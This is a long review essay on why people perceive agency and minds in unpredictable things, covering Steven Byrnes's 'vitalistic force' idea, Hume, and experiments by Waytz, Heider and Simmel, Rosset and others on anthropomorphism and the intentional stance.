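In 2024, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an explanation for why some unpredictable things seem alive and others don't. He started from the idea that the brain is always learning to predict what it will sense next, and compared how well it learns to predict a rock, television static and a live mouse.

If you turn a rock over in your hands, it soon stops surprising you. You can't predict the individual specks in television static, but they don't matter, so you stop paying attention to them and the screen as a whole looks as you expect. But you keep watching a mouse, and it keeps surprising you. The best your brain can do is learn how mice typically behave and expect a little surprise all the time.

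Byrnes thinks the brain turns this expectation into a concept, which he calls "vitalistic force". We often treat our reactions to things as properties of the things, as when we say that a joke is funny or a film is scary. In the same way, he suggests, we experience our continual surprise at the mouse as something in the mouse, which makes it seem animate. Like Hume, he thinks the surprises have to matter to us. But he thinks we project our surprise, whereas Hume thought we project our own thoughts and passions.

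A second concept, "wanting", goes with the first. We say that something wants a result when we can't predict its actions but can predict that they will tend to produce that result. When someone drinks coffee, you can't predict exactly how their hand will move, but you can expect the cup to reach their mouth. Byrnes thinks that people see even a cockroach this way. They aren't surprised when it goes around a small obstacle to reach its hiding place, though some are impressed if it seems to remember something.

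Surprise doesn't always have this effect. Complicated clockwork may keep surprising you, but you can attribute the surprises to your ignorance of how the gears fit together. Byrnes compares this to a white shirt under a red light. The shirt looks red, but you don't think it is red, because you know about the light. He suggests trying this with a worm by imagining it as a vast collection of tiny machines. The worm then feels less alive, even though you can't predict where it will crawl any better than before.

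This improves on the LessWrong post's account of the user and the programmer. A new bug may surprise the programmer as much as the user, but the programmer assumes that the cause is somewhere in the code and that they haven't found it yet. If Byrnes is right, believing that the bug has an explanation is enough to stop the programmer seeing malice in it, even before they find that explanation. This belief may not always be enough, since shminux, writing as a programmer, admitted to personalising especially nasty bugs.

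Byrnes mentions two cases in which being unpredictable and seeming alive don't go together. According to physics, the clicks of a Geiger counter are unpredictable even in principle, but they seem mechanical. Homer Simpson seems alive even in a repeat, when the episode is exactly the same as before. The second case is hard to explain with a theory based on surprise, particularly if the viewer knows every line. Byrnes could say that people first learn the concept from unpredictable people and animals, and then apply it to anything that looks and sounds enough like them.

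A reader doubted that surprise could explain the sense of life at all. Byrnes had described watching a vet put down his dog, whose life seemed to evaporate in moments. The reader thought that people model an animal as having a mind, with goals, emotions and perhaps memories and beliefs, and that they stop using that whole model when the animal dies. Byrnes replied that surprise is only the core of the concept, which picks up many associations over a lifetime. The concept of cold similarly starts with nerves that respond to low temperatures, but people end up talking about cold personalities and the Cold War.

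The reader's objection is good, because an expectation of surprise doesn't by itself include any beliefs or feelings. Byrnes's account is also a hypothesis, which he supports with familiar examples. One way to test it is to convince people that a hidden mechanism causes a thing's odd behaviour. If he is right, the thing should then seem less alive to them, even if they can't predict it any better than before.

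Byrnes concludes that vitalistic force doesn't correspond to anything in the world. He is probably right that surprisingness isn't a property of the mouse, since that depends on who is watching. But "wanting", as he defines it, includes a claim that other people can test. If the mouse keeps reaching its hole by routes we didn't foresee, that is a fact about the mouse, even for an observer who did foresee them. So we can give up the idea of a special force in the mouse and still predict that it will head for its hole.

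### Whether an involuntary origin discredits the attribution

People may see agency because they are frightened or confused, but that doesn't show that there is no agency there. Hume kept the question of why people believe something separate from whether the belief is justified. He began *The Natural History of Religion* by distinguishing religion's foundation in reason from its origin in human nature, and the essay is about the origin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* entry, he examined the foundation in his *Dialogues*, which he arranged to have published after his death.

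In the essay, Hume said that the question about reason was easy, because the whole of nature points to an intelligent author. Not everyone thinks he meant it. The philosopher Lorne Falkenstein (2009) argued that Hume held a consistent, sincere and atheistic view of religion throughout his published works. But Hume's distinction is sound whatever he believed. Even if fear of unknown causes fully explained why people first believed in gods, that alone wouldn't show that there are none.

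A belief's origin counts against it if the same process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Any sufficiently annoying fault would have made the computer user sense a hostile intelligence, so the feeling is no evidence that the computer is hostile. It doesn't matter that the feeling was involuntary. Someone who sees a chair in good light can't help believing it is there, and is almost always right. A gambler who chooses to treat the dice as wanting to land on six learns nothing about the dice by doing so.

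The evolutionary explanation offered in the comments gives a better reason for caution. If failing to notice a predator is 100 times as harmful as running away from nothing, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%. It may then be wrong nearly every time it runs and still be acting sensibly. If people detect agents in the same way, they will often sense one where there is none. That sense would be useful enough to deserve attention, but its usefulness would not be a reason to believe it.

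How confident you can be that something is an agent also depends on how likely that was before you saw the evidence. In the example of the tornado that went your way three times, the evidence favoured a chase by 33 to 1. If you had put the odds of a tornado chasing anyone at one in a million, this would raise them to about one in 30,000. The same evidence about a dog would leave you in very little doubt, because a dog was much more likely to chase you to begin with.

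Neither having nor losing the impression that something is an agent proves whether it is one. Byrnes thinks that trusting this impression leads some people to argue that AI is "just math" and so could never invent new technology or carry out creative plans. They see a special force in human beings and none in a computer chip, and infer that the chip can't do what people do. But a brain is a mechanism too, and it would presumably also stop seeming animate to someone who could see every part of it at work. One commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* was relieved that a thing's moral status doesn't depend on a quality they could see in it only when they didn't understand it.

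Someone who feels that a cleaning robot is trying to get back to its charger can still test the idea by blocking its route. The robot will do the same thing whether the idea came to them involuntarily or they chose to consider it.

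## Experiments on unpredictability and the attribution of minds

Psychologists have tested an idea close to the first premise of that argument, that people come to explain something's behaviour in terms of agency when they can't predict it. Most have measured anthropomorphism, not the intentional stance, by asking people whether a gadget seems to have a mind, free will or emotions.

### Three reasons for seeing minds

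Many of these experiments build on *On seeing human*, in which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others. They proposed three causes, including reminders of humans, such as a robot's face, and a desire for company. In one experiment, making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more humanlike.

The third cause is effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces the term to a 1959 article by the psychologist Robert White. We all know a great deal about people, especially ourselves, and can draw on that knowledge when we want to make sense of something puzzling.

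On this theory, failing to predict something leads people to see a mind in it by making them want to understand it. Someone who can't predict the specks in television static but doesn't care about them should see no mind there. Someone who badly wants to predict a robot should see more of a mind in it than an indifferent observer does, even if both find it equally hard to predict.

The theory also allows people to respond to failed prediction without seeing an agent. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) noted in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that people will anthropomorphise a thing only if it can remind them of humans. Otherwise they may try to make sense of it in some other way. In other researchers' experiments, people who felt a loss of control saw more patterns in random information or put more trust in God.

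### Computers that misbehave

Waytz and colleagues reported six studies of effectance motivation. The first asked students about their own computers. All the students marked on a 112-millimetre line how often they had trouble with the computer or its software. On another line, 49 marked how much the computer appeared to have a mind of its own, and the other 63 marked how much it seemed to behave as if it had its own beliefs and desires.

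Students who had trouble with their computers more often gave higher answers to both questions, with a correlation of 0.52 for having a mind and 0.34 for beliefs and desires. How often the computers gave trouble could therefore account for about 27% of the variation in the first set of answers and 12% in the second.

The wording may explain part of the first result. In English, "it has a mind of its own" is a common way of saying that something won't do as it is told, so a student could agree just because the computer kept going wrong. The question about beliefs and desires doesn't use this idiom, and its correlation was weaker. But with so few students, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

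A correlation also can't show that the trouble caused the impression. Waytz and colleagues pointed out that students with troublesome computers might differ from the others in how long they had owned their computers or how much they knew about computers.

### Thirty gadgets

To find out whether unpredictability causes people to see minds, the researchers asked 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets from written descriptions. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Half the participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. The other half read that it would do one or the other, and that nobody could predict which. Each participant read descriptions of 15 predictable gadgets and 15 unpredictable ones, and the researchers told them to take the questions literally.

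Participants rated each gadget from 1 to 7 on whether it seemed to have a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average rating was 1.69 for the predictable gadgets and 2.02 for the unpredictable ones. If the descriptions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about twice in a thousand experiments. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient than the predictable ones, and about equally strong, so they weren't giving the unpredictable gadgets higher ratings for everything.

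The findings are unlikely to be explained by the word "unpredictable" simply bringing humans to mind. The researchers asked another 39 people which kind of movement is more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. When asked which kind of behaviour in a device would remind them most of a human, 15 chose predictable, 17 chose unpredictable and seven chose neither.

The intentional stance doesn't explain the result either. Whichever description they read, people can suppose that Clocky "wants" its owner out of bed and expect it to make snoozing difficult. But this goal doesn't help them predict whether the unpredictable Clocky will run or jump, because either would serve the purpose. People therefore didn't see slightly more of a mind in it because attributing a goal gave them a better prediction.

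### Inside the scanner

In the third study, 23 people answered similar questions while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They first studied the 30 gadgets and two new ones until they could say without a mistake which were unpredictable. In the scanner, they rated from 1 to 5 how much each gadget had a mind of its own. The average rating was 1.58 for the predictable gadgets and 2.73 for the unpredictable ones.

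This gap is much larger than the one in the previous study, perhaps partly because the idiom was the only question this time. Participants had also just memorised which gadgets were unpredictable, and a coloured background reminded them of this during the task.

Only one area of the brain, low in the middle of the front, was more active when people rated the unpredictable gadgets. People use this area when they think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a figure of speech. They acknowledged that the area has other functions, including processing rewards and noticing wrong predictions. To narrow down the explanation, they showed that its activity rose and fell with that of several other areas people use to think about minds.

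The scans are reasonable evidence that people thought more about minds when they rated the unpredictable gadgets. But people were answering a question about minds at the time, so the scans can't show whether they would have thought about a gadget's mind if nobody had asked.

### Unpredictable or out of control

The predictable gadgets were also the ones their owners could program. To check that the descriptions had worked, the researchers in the second study asked people how much they could control each gadget, not how well they could predict it. The average answer was 5.11 out of 7 for the programmable gadgets and 2.85 for the others. The difference in mind ratings might therefore come from a lack of control and have little to do with prediction.

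The two descriptions also differ in who seems to decide what Clocky does. If you program it to run away, it is carrying out your choice, but otherwise the choice seems to be its own. That alone could lead someone to credit Clocky with a little more of a mind, even if it ran away every morning.

An earlier experiment also suggests that control matters. Barrett and Johnson (2003), in *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, studied how people described marbles that moved as if they were alive. People who could not control the marbles used more intentional language than people who could. Waytz and colleagues objected that the experiment only counted how often people used such words, so those without control may simply have said more. People who control a marble also know that they are responsible for its movements, so they have less reason to look for an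 agent in it.

In 2008, Epley, Waytz and others asked people to rate two dogs on traits such as having a conscious will, and on how similar each was to other forms of life, from bacteria to humans. A separate group had judged one of the dogs to be less predictable. People rated that dog as more humanlike, and those with a strong desire for control rated both dogs as more humanlike than other people did. Waytz and colleagues later admitted that the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness.

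Everyday examples suggest that neither unpredictability nor a lack of control is enough by itself to make something seem to have a mind. People who live near a church can't control its bells but know exactly when they will ring, and dice and the weather are hard to predict but seldom seem to have minds.

### A robot that answers at random

The fourth study kept control the same for everyone. At a science museum in Chicago, 55 visitors sat at a computer and asked a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions about anything they liked. They didn't know that its answers had nothing to do with their questions. For one group, it answered "yes" five times and "no" five times in a random order. It answered "yes" eight times out of ten for another group, and "no" eight times out of ten for the last.

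| Asimo's answers | How predictable it seemed (1 to 5) | How much of a mind it seemed to have (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half yes, half no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| Mostly yes | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| Mostly no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

Groups that found the robot less predictable attributed more of a mind to it. The difference between the first and last groups was convincing, but the difference between the first two could have been due to chance.

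This is better evidence about prediction than the gadget studies, because no participant could program the robot. However, a robot that gives mixed answers also seems more likely to be listening. Someone who asks ten unrelated questions and hears "no" to eight of them may suspect that the robot would say "no" to anything. A mixture is roughly what they would expect from something that understood and considered each question. In that case, people would attribute a mind to the robot because it behaved as if it had one, not because they had failed to predict its answers.

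Waytz and colleagues also asked how well people understood Asimo's thought process. The answers were about the same in all three groups and were almost unrelated to how predictable people found the robot. One commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* had suggested that people see agency in what they feel they don't understand, whether or not they can predict it. The study doesn't support that idea, although the researchers suspected that some visitors thought the question was about the robot's software.

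### Paying people to predict

The first four studies changed how the thing behaved, or how people thought it behaved. In the fifth, Waytz and colleagues changed only how much people wanted to predict it. They showed 63 people six short videos of a robot called R1 doing things like putting dishes away or taking a beer from the fridge. Each video stopped before the end, and a sentence gave two possible endings. For example, after a person hit the robot, it would either strike back or retreat. One group had to predict the ending, knowing they would earn a dollar for each correct answer. The other group just read the sentence.

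Before anyone saw the endings, both groups rated, from 1 to 7, how much R1 had a mind of its own, intentions, desires, consciousness and emotions. The average rating was 2.20 for those trying to win money and 1.65 for the others. Both groups had seen the same robot do the same things, so its behaviour can't explain the difference.

The money may have affected more than the ratings of R1's mind. The group that could earn it also rated the robot about a third of a point higher on qualities such as usefulness and durability. That increase might have been chance, but so might the difference between it and the increase of just over half a point for having a mind. People who watch a robot closely may rate it higher on most things. Also, only the group that could earn money had to make predictions, so the task might have had the same effect without the money.

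Expecting to deal with something in person may also make people want to predict it more. In another experiment, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot saw it as more humanlike and were more willing to accept it, whereas people had found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive than the programmable ones.

### Feeling able to predict

If people see minds in things because they want to understand and predict them, seeing a mind should satisfy that wish at least a little. Waytz and colleagues tested this in their last study by showing 42 people videos of a puppy, a robot with a face, the alarm clock Clocky and some moving geometric shapes. They told each person to think of two of these as if they were people, with humanlike emotions and intentions, and to describe the other two objectively, considering only behaviour they could see. Participants wrote a short essay about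 each one, then rated how well they understood it and how well they could predict its behaviour.

People felt they understood and could predict things slightly better after thinking of them as people. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was barely statistically significant.

The study measured how confident people were that they could predict behaviour, not how accurately they predicted it. Someone may feel sure what a puppy will do next and be wrong. The fifth study could have addressed accuracy, because participants made predictions that turned out to be right or wrong, but Waytz and colleagues didn't report whether people who saw more of a mind in R1 won more money.

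The comparison also didn't test mechanistic descriptions fairly. People in the objective condition had to consider only what they could see, so they couldn't think about Clocky's motor or how its designers meant it to work, and were left with no explanation of its behaviour. An engineer who knew that Clocky turns left whenever it bumps into something might feel more able to predict it than someone who imagined it was running away in fear.

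People may also attribute minds differently when explaining behaviour than when predicting it. Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, showed people videos in which one moving object helped or hindered another. People anthropomorphised harmful behaviour more than helpful behaviour when explaining what had happened, but helpful behaviour more than harmful behaviour when predicting what would happen next.

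This complicates Hume's idea that people see malice in whatever hurts them. The idea may be true of how people explain a harm that has already happened, but not of how they predict what will happen next. A computer user who blames a crash on spite may still predict the next one by remembering which program was open last time. The evidence is mixed even for explanations. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which people attributed less agency to agents that did harm than to those that did not.

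### Which part of a mind helps with prediction

The ratings in these studies combine several mental attributes, such as having goals and being conscious, that the intentional stance treats separately. Knowing what the robot R1 is trying to do helps people predict what it will do with a beer, but knowing whether it is conscious doesn't help much. If people attribute minds in order to predict, they should be more interested in goals and plans than in feelings.

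Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, found this when they asked Americans about other countries. In the first experiment, 77 people imagined working for a government agency that was dealing with an enemy country. Some had to predict what the country would do next, and the others had to establish friendly relations with it. They then ranked six mental states the country might have from the most useful for their task (1) to the least (6). Three concerned agency, such as having goals, and three concerned experience, such as having feelings.

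People who had to predict the country's actions gave the states concerned with agency an average rank of 2.40, compared with 3.01 among those who had to make friends with it. In a second experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between teams that would study the country's capacities for planning, acting on purpose, emotion and feeling. Those who wanted to predict its actions spent about $66 million on planning and acting on purpose, compared with $60 million for those who wanted friendly relations. A third experiment with 306 people found a similar difference when the country was China.

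The differences were modest, and both groups thought agency was more useful than experience. But we would expect these differences if people use the intentional stance as a tool for prediction. The researchers also asked participants to consider what would help them, and participants had time to do so, which looks much more like choosing a method than being unable to avoid one.

We can learn less about machines from these experiments, because they were about a country, which consists of people who make plans. Participants only had to decide which of its mental states to study first, not whether to treat it as having goals.

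### Reflex, decision or search

The averages in the other studies were low, even when something was unpredictable or people had money at stake. The table shows each average as a percentage, where 0% means "not at all" and 100% is the highest possible answer.

| Study | Predictable, or no money at stake | Unpredictable, or money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty gadgets | 12% | 17% |
| Brain scans | 15% | 43% |
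| Asimo, mostly "no" compared with mixed answers | 7% | 22% |
| R1 videos | 11% | 20% |

Most people evidently did not conclude that the gadgets had minds. Four of the 23 people in the scanner gave every gadget the lowest rating, including those they had just learned were unpredictable. If failed prediction forced people to believe in a mind, we would expect much higher ratings and nobody to give every gadget the lowest one.

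Low ratings are weaker evidence about impressions, which can persist after people know they are mistaken, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. People might briefly sense that Clocky had intentions, then set that impression aside before choosing a number, especially after being told to answer literally. The ratings don't show how often this happened.

The questions may also have prompted some of the judgements they were meant to measure. Someone reading about a toaster that prints either the word "cloudy" or a picture of a cloud has no need to wonder whether it has free will until a researcher asks. The reader then needs some basis for an answer, and the toaster's unpredictability may be the only relevant detail in the description. Wegner and Bargh noticed the same difficulty in research on how people judge character. Such experiments can show what affects people's answers, but not that people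 make the judgement unprompted.

The effect of money is harder to explain if seeing a mind in something is a reflex, because a reflex would occur whether or not people were paid. If people see more of a mind in R1 when they have a reason to predict what it will do, the process depends at least partly on their goals.

That doesn't make seeing a mind in the robot a free decision. To control the process in Moors's sense, the people watching R1 would have needed the goal of seeing a mind in it. Their goal was to predict its next action, and nobody reported deciding to see a mind in it as a way to earn a dollar. Hunger makes people notice bakeries they would otherwise have walked past, but they don't decide to notice them. Seeing a mind in a puzzling machine may likewise be part of a search for understanding that people start for their own reasons but don't fully direct.

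Researchers could test this by paying all participants for correct answers but giving only some of them a list of the rules the robot follows. If people see minds only because they need to predict behaviour, participants with the list should be less inclined to see a mind in the robot.

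## Experiments on whether people see agency automatically and can stop

Researchers in the gadget experiments asked people directly whether a thing had a mind, which may have suggested the idea to them. Heider and Simmel (1944) had asked a much more open question in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They filmed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moving around for about two and a half minutes. The only other thing in view was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

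All but one of the women described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who arrives with another man. The men fight and the girl hides in the room. The first man follows her in, but she escapes with the second, and the first breaks down the walls in a rage. All 33 said that the triangles fought, that the large one was shut in the house and tried to get out, and that it chased the other two.

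The remaining woman wrote about a solid triangle entering a rectangle. Even she called the triangle "he" near the end, and wrote that it found no opening and so broke through the sides. Heider and Simmel described the film to their readers in similar language, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. Dennett later made the same point about descriptions of people.

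Two more groups saw the film, but their answers are weaker evidence of what people do unprompted. Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in the second group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. The 44 women in the third group saw the film backwards and had to say what kind of person each shape was. All but two described human actions, though their stories varied much more.

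The effect doesn't depend on this film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested 32 new videos on 66 people, and *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that such videos can show stories other than fights in as little as 13 seconds.

None of this shows that anyone believed the shapes had minds. One of the women, plainly enjoying herself, wrote about lovers in a two-dimensional world and regretted not having caught their exact conversation. The stories don't even prove that everyone had an impression of agency, since telling a story may just be the easiest way to describe the film. The philosopher Mason Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, argues that we literally perceive some things as agents and don't just judge that they are. If so, the impression should be hard to get rid of even when it gets in the way.

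### Darts that seem to hunt

In earlier experiments, people always had a reason to pay attention to the moving shapes, either to describe or avoid them. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2015), in *The automaticity of perceiving animacy*, gave people a reason to ignore them. Participants used a mouse to move a small disc around a screen and collect ten dots, one after another, as quickly as they could. The researchers told them to ignore the thirteen darts and a circle that drifted around in the background.

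The darts always moved at random, but where they pointed varied between rounds. In some rounds, every dart kept pointing at the participant's disc, which makes darts look as if they are hunting it. In others, they pointed at right angles to the disc, or at the drifting circle.

The 40 participants took longer to collect the dots when the darts pointed at their disc than in either of the other conditions. Both differences had an effect size of 0.34, so the average slowdown was about a third of the standard deviation of the slowdown across people. If these slowdowns followed a normal distribution, about 63 people in 100 would be slower when the darts seemed to hunt them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people and found effects of about 0.25, which would make roughly 60 people in 100 slower. The delay was only a few seconds over the whole experiment. In an earlier study where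 people had to avoid the darts, the same illusion made them up to 40% less successful.

This is the best evidence that the response is unintended and hard to stop, because participants had nothing to gain from noticing the darts and were trying not to. However, the researchers measured how quickly people moved, not what they saw, and something that points at you might grab your attention without seeming alive. The rounds in which the darts pointed at the circle show that pointing at the same thing isn't enough to produce the effect, but they don't rule out that being pointed at simply grabs attention.

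Participants also didn't behave as if they expected the darts to attack. In all conditions, they took equally direct routes to the dots, kept about the same distance from the darts and touched them about as often. If they had expected the darts to chase them, they would probably have steered away. The darts may therefore have seemed to them like agents without leading them to use the intentional stance. Using it would have led to poor predictions, since the darts weren't heading anywhere in particular.

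Ignoring something is also different from trying to see it another way. Nobody asked these participants to see the darts as drifting triangles, so we don't know whether they could have. Beliefs can affect such responses. In *Biological motion and animacy belief induce similar effects on involuntary shifts of attention* (2019), Chandler-Mather, Welsh and colleagues found that believing a moving dot was animate affected people's attention much as lifelike movement did.

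Finding a chase can take effort, even if the chase may be hard to ignore once you have noticed it. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, people looked for one shape chasing another among distractors. They took longer and made more mistakes when there were more shapes, which suggests that they had to check the shapes one after another.

### On purpose or by accident

Much of the research on effort is about human actions. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) proposed that people judge every action to be intentional by default and have to think harder to see it as an accident. In her first experiment, people read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether someone would do this on purpose or by accident. One group had 2.4 seconds for each sentence and the other had 5 seconds.

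The critical sentences described things that people usually do by accident but could do on purpose, such as breaking a vase. *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) reports that the hurried group judged 22% of these to be intentional, compared with 15% in the other group. In another of Rosset's experiments, people using their own words also tended to describe such actions as deliberate, even when nobody had mentioned a choice between purpose and accident.

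Eisenkoeck repeated the first experiment online with 294 people. The table shows how often they judged each kind of action to be intentional.

| Kind of action | With 5 seconds | With 2.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly accidental, such as sneezing from allergies | 5% | 12% |
| Usually accidental, such as breaking a vase | 27% | 32% |
| Usually deliberate, such as ripping a piece of paper | 73% | 68% |
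| Clearly deliberate, such as baking a cake | 96% | 91% |

The result for usually accidental actions agrees with Rosset's, and the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. But all four percentages moved towards 50%, as they would if people in a hurry guessed more often. If people in a hurry saw everything as intentional, they should have called all four kinds of action intentional more often.

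To deal with careless answers, Eisenkoeck removed everyone who had misjudged more than one of the clear cases. Among the 207 people left, the hurried group still judged more of the usually accidental actions to be intentional (28% compared with 23%), while the two groups gave almost the same answers about usually deliberate ones. This is better evidence for Rosset's theory, but the exclusions removed 41% of the hurried group and only 21% of the other, so the remaining people may not have been comparable. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* found that in similar experiments, on whether people think that things exist for a purpose, a general tendency to accept false explanations when hurried could account for the difference between the groups.

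Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, found that hurrying people did not make them more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing an accident took more thought. However, Eisenkoeck noted that the hurried group gave more intentional answers when all the ambiguous sentences were counted together, and considered this a partial replication.

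Giving people something to remember also leaves them with less capacity for thought. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, showed people videos of a finger strapped to a key. They told them that either the person was pressing the key or a hidden mechanism was pulling the finger down. In fact, the mechanism produced the same movement in every video. Some participants had to remember one or six digits while they watched.

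In a laboratory experiment with 42 people, those with nothing to remember judged the movement intentional 62% of the time, compared with 65% for those remembering one digit and 62% for those remembering six. In an online experiment with 323 people, the figures were 59%, 61% and 63%, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Eisenkoeck and colleagues concluded that Rosset's theory needs revising, though they admitted that the videos may have shown too little of the person to trigger the bias. People chose "intentional" more than half the time, but this could be a sensible guess, since fingers on keys are usually pressing them.

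Rosset's theory also implies that people should judge more actions to be accidental as they grow up and get better at overriding their first response. In her thesis, Eisenkoeck found no such change among 312 people aged 12 to 67. But she cites an experiment that supports the theory, in which drunk people judged more ambiguous actions to be intentional than sober people did. Alcohol affects so many mental abilities that it is hard to say which one caused the difference.

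Even if Rosset is right, her theory is about doing things on purpose, which isn't what Dennett meant by "intentional". Someone who says a woman broke the vase because she didn't see it is still explaining the accident by what she knew and was trying to do. People who decide between purpose and accident have usually taken the intentional stance already, and are working out which beliefs and desires to attribute.

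How people describe an action also affects whether they judge it intentional. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports five studies in which people judged simple behaviours to be intentional whatever they learned about the person's state of mind. The researchers argued that such information matters more for abstract behaviours. For instance, most of us would readily agree that someone waved on purpose, but we would want to know more before saying that he meant to insult the host.

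### What the resting brain is ready for

In *The Default Mode of Human Brain Function Primes the Intentional Stance*, Spunt, Meyer and Lieberman (2015) asked whether the brain's activity at rest prepares people to take the intentional stance. When people have nothing in particular to do, a network of brain areas becomes more active than it is during tasks such as mental arithmetic. Many of these areas are also active when people think about other people's minds.

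Researchers scanned the brains of 21 people while they answered 120 yes-or-no questions. For 40 questions, participants judged whether a sentence correctly described the state of mind of someone in a photograph. For another 40, they saw the same photographs with sentences about the person's body or physical behaviour. A report by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society gives the example of a man looking at a book in a library, where "He is gaining knowledge" is about his mind and "He is looking at a book" is about his body. The other 40 questions were arithmetic. Participants looked at a cross on the screen between questions.

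People tended to answer questions about someone's mind correctly faster when an area in the upper middle part of the front of the brain had been more active during the pause before the question. The relationship was strong (t = 5.71) and did not appear for questions about bodies or arithmetic. In a separate task, people with more activity in this area at rest also tended to be relatively quick at questions about minds (a correlation of 0.50) and to report better social skills (0.57). The researchers warned that 21 people were too few for a proper study of individual differences.

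The results suggest that what the brain does between tasks can make it easier to think about minds. They don't show that people take the intentional stance without meaning to, since the researchers told participants which kind of judgement to make. The researchers also didn't change anyone's resting activity to test its effect. Every photograph showed a person, so we can't tell whether people are equally ready to see minds in machines.

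The same data show that people can easily do without the stance, at least for a moment. They answered 96% of the questions about bodies correctly, taking 1.96 seconds on average, and 97% of those about minds, taking 2.02 seconds. The difference in speed could have been due to chance. If people had to suppress thoughts about someone's mind before describing the body, we would expect questions about bodies to take longer.

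### Viewers who see only shapes

In 2004, Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs reported on a patient with damage to both amygdalas, structures deep in the brain that help people process emotion. She described Heider and Simmel's film entirely in terms of shapes and movements, not as the fight and escape that other viewers describe. Her eyesight was normal and she could describe other social scenes in social terms, so she had the concepts and vocabulary but didn't apply them to the triangles without prompting.

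Later work suggests that such damage affects some kinds of anthropomorphism more than others. *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala* tested three people with damage to one part of the amygdala. It distinguished anthropomorphism prompted by a social cue, such as a face, from anthropomorphism that depends on what the person already knows or imagines, as when someone treats a plain machine as alive. It reported that only the second kind needs this part of the amygdala.

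*Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes a man with severe memory problems who likewise described such a film without using words for living things or mentioning anyone's inner states. Yet he did normally or nearly normally on several standard tests of understanding other people's minds. These cases are rare, and we can't tell from a description whether someone had no impression of agency or just didn't mention it. Still, they suggest that people can see the movements clearly and know a good deal about minds without applying that knowledge to the movements.

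Ami Klin (2000) showed the film to 60 adolescents and adults, all with verbal intelligence in the normal range. Twenty had a diagnosis of autism, 20 had one of Asperger's syndrome, which doctors now count as a form of autism, and 20 had neither. The autistic viewers mentioned only about a quarter of the social elements in the film, and much of what they attributed to the shapes had little to do with the plot.

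Autistic people who don't see a love triangle in Heider and Simmel's film may still see agency elsewhere. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a survey in which 56% of autistic participants said they personified objects, and suggests that perceiving moving shapes in mental terms may be different from explicitly saying that a thing has a mind. Eisenkoeck found that autistic people were more likely than others to judge ambiguous human actions intentional.

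### How early it begins

Infants can't tell us what they see, but they tend to look longer at things they don't expect. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) used this tendency in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They repeatedly showed infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they removed the barrier. Sometimes the small circle made the same jump, and sometimes it went straight to the larger circle.

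The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which no longer had any point, than at the straight path, which was new. If they had only learned how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them more. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when nothing was in its way didn't show this preference. The first group apparently expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal, much as adults do in inverse planning.

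The infants could make this prediction from a goal and an obstacle, without supposing that the circle believed anything, so the experiment shows at most part of the intentional stance. It also doesn't show that the response is involuntary. The infants' young age isn't evidence of that, because children begin to walk at about the same age and can choose whether to walk.

Monkeys may not respond to the shapes as people do. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* measured how long monkeys looked at different parts of similar videos and didn't find the pattern that people show. This may be because some of the videos depict actions such as mockery and seduction, which probably mean nothing to a monkey even if it sees the triangles as agents.

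### A detector that prefers false alarms

Researchers who study religion have proposed that people evolved to see too many agents rather than miss a dangerous one. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that this is why people interpret the world as humanlike. If you find stones laid out in a pattern, wrongly assuming that someone arranged them does little harm, but overlooking someone whose interests conflict with yours may do a lot. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that makes them quick to infer an agent when something moves in a way that inanimate objects don't. He used it to help explain why people believe in gods and spirits. Anders Lisdorf later proposed that the mechanism detects purposes as well as agents (reviewed by Freire and colleagues).

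Even if false alarms prevent more harm than they cause, many mechanisms could produce them. A person might jump at any sudden noise, for example, and only then wonder whether somebody made it. Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence that people see agents where there are none, and do so more often when missing one would be dangerous.

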